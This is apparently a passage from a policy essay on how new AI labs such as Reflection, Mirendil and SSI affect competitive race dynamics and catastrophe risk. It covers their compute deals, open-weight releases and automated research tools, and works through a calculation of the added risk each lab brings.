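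Reflection rents much of its compute. It has billion-dollar deals with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). SpaceX provides its share from its Colossus 2 data centre, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. Elon Musk leads SpaceX and founded xAI, so Reflection depends partly on the owner of a rival lab and uses chips that xAI might otherwise have had.

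Reflection's first model, Beam, shows how far the company is from the frontier. One stage of its training used 10,500 advanced Nvidia chips for four weeks, according to Under30CEO's *Open Weight Models Get a Big Test With Reflection's Beam* (2026), which relays the company's own post. That is about 7 million chip-hours, or $21 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour, not counting the main training run. A frontier-sized model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. FutureSearch's central forecast for Reflection's first frontier model is October 2031.

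Reflection published Beam's weights and the recipes for the later stages of its training on 16 October 2026 (Deutscher 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). Reflection compares the model with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Daily Upside places it ahead of any other American open model and slightly behind the best Chinese ones. So Beam probably gave the public few abilities it couldn't already get from other open models.

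Beam could still add to the danger because it may be cheap to run. Reflection says Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tasks with a quarter to a third of the computing, though nobody outside the company had confirmed this when it announced the model. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. If Beam were equally good at hacking and used proportionally less computing there too, the same attack would cost about $12 to $15. Beam's training recipes could also help other developers, however Beam ranks against other models.

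Reflection's chief executive argues that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*). This argument applies equally to dangerous and harmless models, so it sets no limit on what to publish. Thinking Machines Lab is more cautious. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the lab accepts that a release is irreversible, and it plans to test each model, judge whether defenders are ready, and release in stages. It aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Anyone judging Reflection should look for a similar plan, above all a test result that would make it keep a model closed.

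A rule on compute that applied to all labs would barely constrain Reflection while it trails the leaders, but a rule against publishing the weights of models above some level of capability would threaten its whole business. The US government might not want to impose the second rule, because it has brokered a deal for Reflection to help build South Korea's own AI and wants allies to use American models instead of Chinese ones.

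Reflection does more for its customers' independence than for the industry's, because customers can keep the weights they download. A customer with last year's weights can do little to counter a leader with a far more capable model, and Reflection itself relies on Nvidia, Musk and the White House.

### A lab that automates AI research

Mirendil may affect the race most through what it sells to others. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic to start it after barely a year there, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026). They want to sell the kind of self-improving AI that large labs keep to themselves. Mirendil (2026) announced in November that it had raised another $1 billion from investors including Google. The Wall Street Journal reported a $5 billion valuation, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (MoveTheNeedle.news,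 2026).

Mirendil's founders bring scarce knowledge from Anthropic, where Neyshabur helped lead a team that aimed to build an AI scientist and Mehta started an effort to automate AI research. If they had stayed, their work would have sped up a leading lab. At Mirendil, it may speed up many smaller developers instead, and Anthropic may be slightly slower without them.

Mirendil's first results suggest that such tools can replace some engineers. One researcher, directing AI agents, trained a coding model called Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of compute. The company says agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code. Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3's spread estimated that a developer with about $10 million for compute needed roughly four experienced people. The two models are too different for an exact comparison, but Mirendil seems to have reduced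 the need for staff much more than the need for money.

It isn't yet clear how good the results are. In Mirendil's own test of five models, Mirendil-Base had the second-best average score at predicting code. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that the test doesn't measure whether the model can write fixes that work. According to a Chinese trade report, *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026), Mirendil is also training two much larger models, the larger of which would have between 2 and 10 trillion parameters.

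Even Mirendil's investors don't describe it as a rival to the leaders in general models. In *Investing in Mirendil*, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) write that large models take tens of billions of dollars to train, that the big labs' advantage is compounding, and that it makes sense for those labs to keep developing the core abilities of frontier models. Investors usually exaggerate a startup's prospects, so this is fairly good evidence that Mirendil won't soon be a peer of OpenAI. FutureSearch didn't include Mirendil in its forecasts, but it expects Discovery Loop, which has also raised $1.2 billion, to have its first frontier model in 2038.

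Mirendil could still speed up the race. Its platform, Lor, which was in private beta in November, runs hundreds of agents that write code and carry out experiments for days. It works with other developers' models as well as Mirendil's own. If the leaders already have better tools, Lor mostly helps the labs behind them, which shortens the time defenders have before a new ability spreads. If the leaders' tools are worse, they might buy Lor or copy it, and the frontier would move faster.

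Common rules written for companies that train large models might miss Mirendil. A limit on each lab's compute wouldn't cover a tool that makes every customer's compute more productive. But a rule that let labs do capability research only with models some months old would affect Mirendil directly, because newer models would make Lor better. The November announcement contains no commitments on safety or on who may use Lor, though most companies wouldn't put them in a funding announcement. While the platform is invitation-only, Mirendil can choose its customers. Outsiders would learn more from its policy for choosing them than from a general statement about safety.

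Mirendil is the least independent of the three. Google invests in it, supplies it with chips and competes with it, and Nvidia has invested too. Lor could make other small teams less dependent on the large labs' engineers, but those teams would still have to pay somebody for chips.

### A worked sum for the pressure on other labs

The race models allow a rough calculation of one effect, the extra haste a new lab causes. In Gan's main case, going from two evenly matched labs to three adds 22 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, and going from three to four adds 6. To apply this to a newcomer that might never catch up, multiply by the chance that it does:

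added risk = chance of becoming a peer × risk added by one more peer

At a 5 per cent chance, a newcomer adds 0.05 × 22, or 1.1 points, to a race between two labs, and 0.05 × 6, or 0.3 points, to a race between three.

| Labs already level with each other | Added if the newcomer is certain to catch up | At a 1% chance | At a 5% chance | At a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 points | 0.22 | 1.1 | 11 |
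| 3 | 6 points | 0.06 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gan describes his figures as a scenario, and they start from an assumed 75 per cent risk with three labs. They are not estimates of the real risk from SSI, Reflection, Mirendil or any other lab. The zeros appear because four labs in his model are already at their maximum research share.

The added risk depends most on the new lab's chance of catching up. Raising that chance from 1 to 50 per cent multiplies the added risk by 50, while changing the number of leaders from three to two multiplies it by less than four. Interpolating between Gan's published results for his fixed-danger version gives an added risk of roughly 19 points for a third lab, 8 for a fourth and 4 for a fifth, if each is certain to catch up. At a 5 per cent chance, these fall to about 1, 0.4 and 0.2 points, so the choice of version matters much less than the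 chance of catching up.

That chance depends heavily on when the race ends. FutureSearch's two figures for SSI, 10 and 50 per cent, are for dates more than three years apart. Both are probably too high for this calculation, because FutureSearch counts any model in the top five as frontier, whereas the labs in Gan's analysis are level with one another. Someone who expects the decisive period to be over by 2029 should use a much smaller number than someone who expects it to begin in 2032.

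The sum leaves out what a lab publishes, whether it would agree to a common rule, and how much it limits others' power. For Mirendil, these omissions matter more than the result. Its chance of becoming a peer may be tiny, but a tool that speeds up many other labs could change how many of them become peers.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count labs instead of near-peers, but it is also wrong to dismiss every newcomer because each has a small chance of catching up. If a dozen serious contenders each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one caught up would be 46 per cent. In Gan's main case with three leaders, only the first to catch up would add anything, so the dozen together would add about 2.8 points. That is nine times the figure for one lab, and it is more useful for judging the whole boom.

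A second mistake is to ignore what the founders and customers would otherwise have done. Sutskever had fallen out with Altman, so without SSI he might well have started or joined another competing lab. SSI's 0.3 points would fall to 0.15 if there were a 50 per cent chance that an equally strong lab would have taken its place. Mirendil's founders, by contrast, had jobs at Anthropic, a leading lab, so the calculation should include Anthropic's loss. Many of Beam's users would probably have downloaded a Chinese model instead, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much Beam added to the spread of AI.

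People also treat a safety-minded founding statement as evidence of how a lab will behave. Suppose that nine in ten careful labs would publish one, but six in ten careless labs would do the same to attract staff. Someone who thought a lab had an even chance of being careful should then raise that chance only to 60 per cent. An action that requires a sacrifice is better evidence. If four in ten careful labs would delay a valuable model over a safety problem, but only one in 20 careless labs would, a delay should raise the same even chance to 89 per cent. SSI has had little opportunity to provide such evidence because it had no product to delay.

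Finally, it is easy to count the same harm or benefit twice. In Gan's fixed-danger version, the 8 points for a fourth lab already include the danger from its own system, so adding a separate accident risk for that lab would count the danger again. In his main version, the 6 points come only from the extra haste, so the fourth lab's accident risk can be added separately. If Reflection limits the leaders' power only by giving their customers an open model to switch to, then customer choice and the check on power should count as one benefit.
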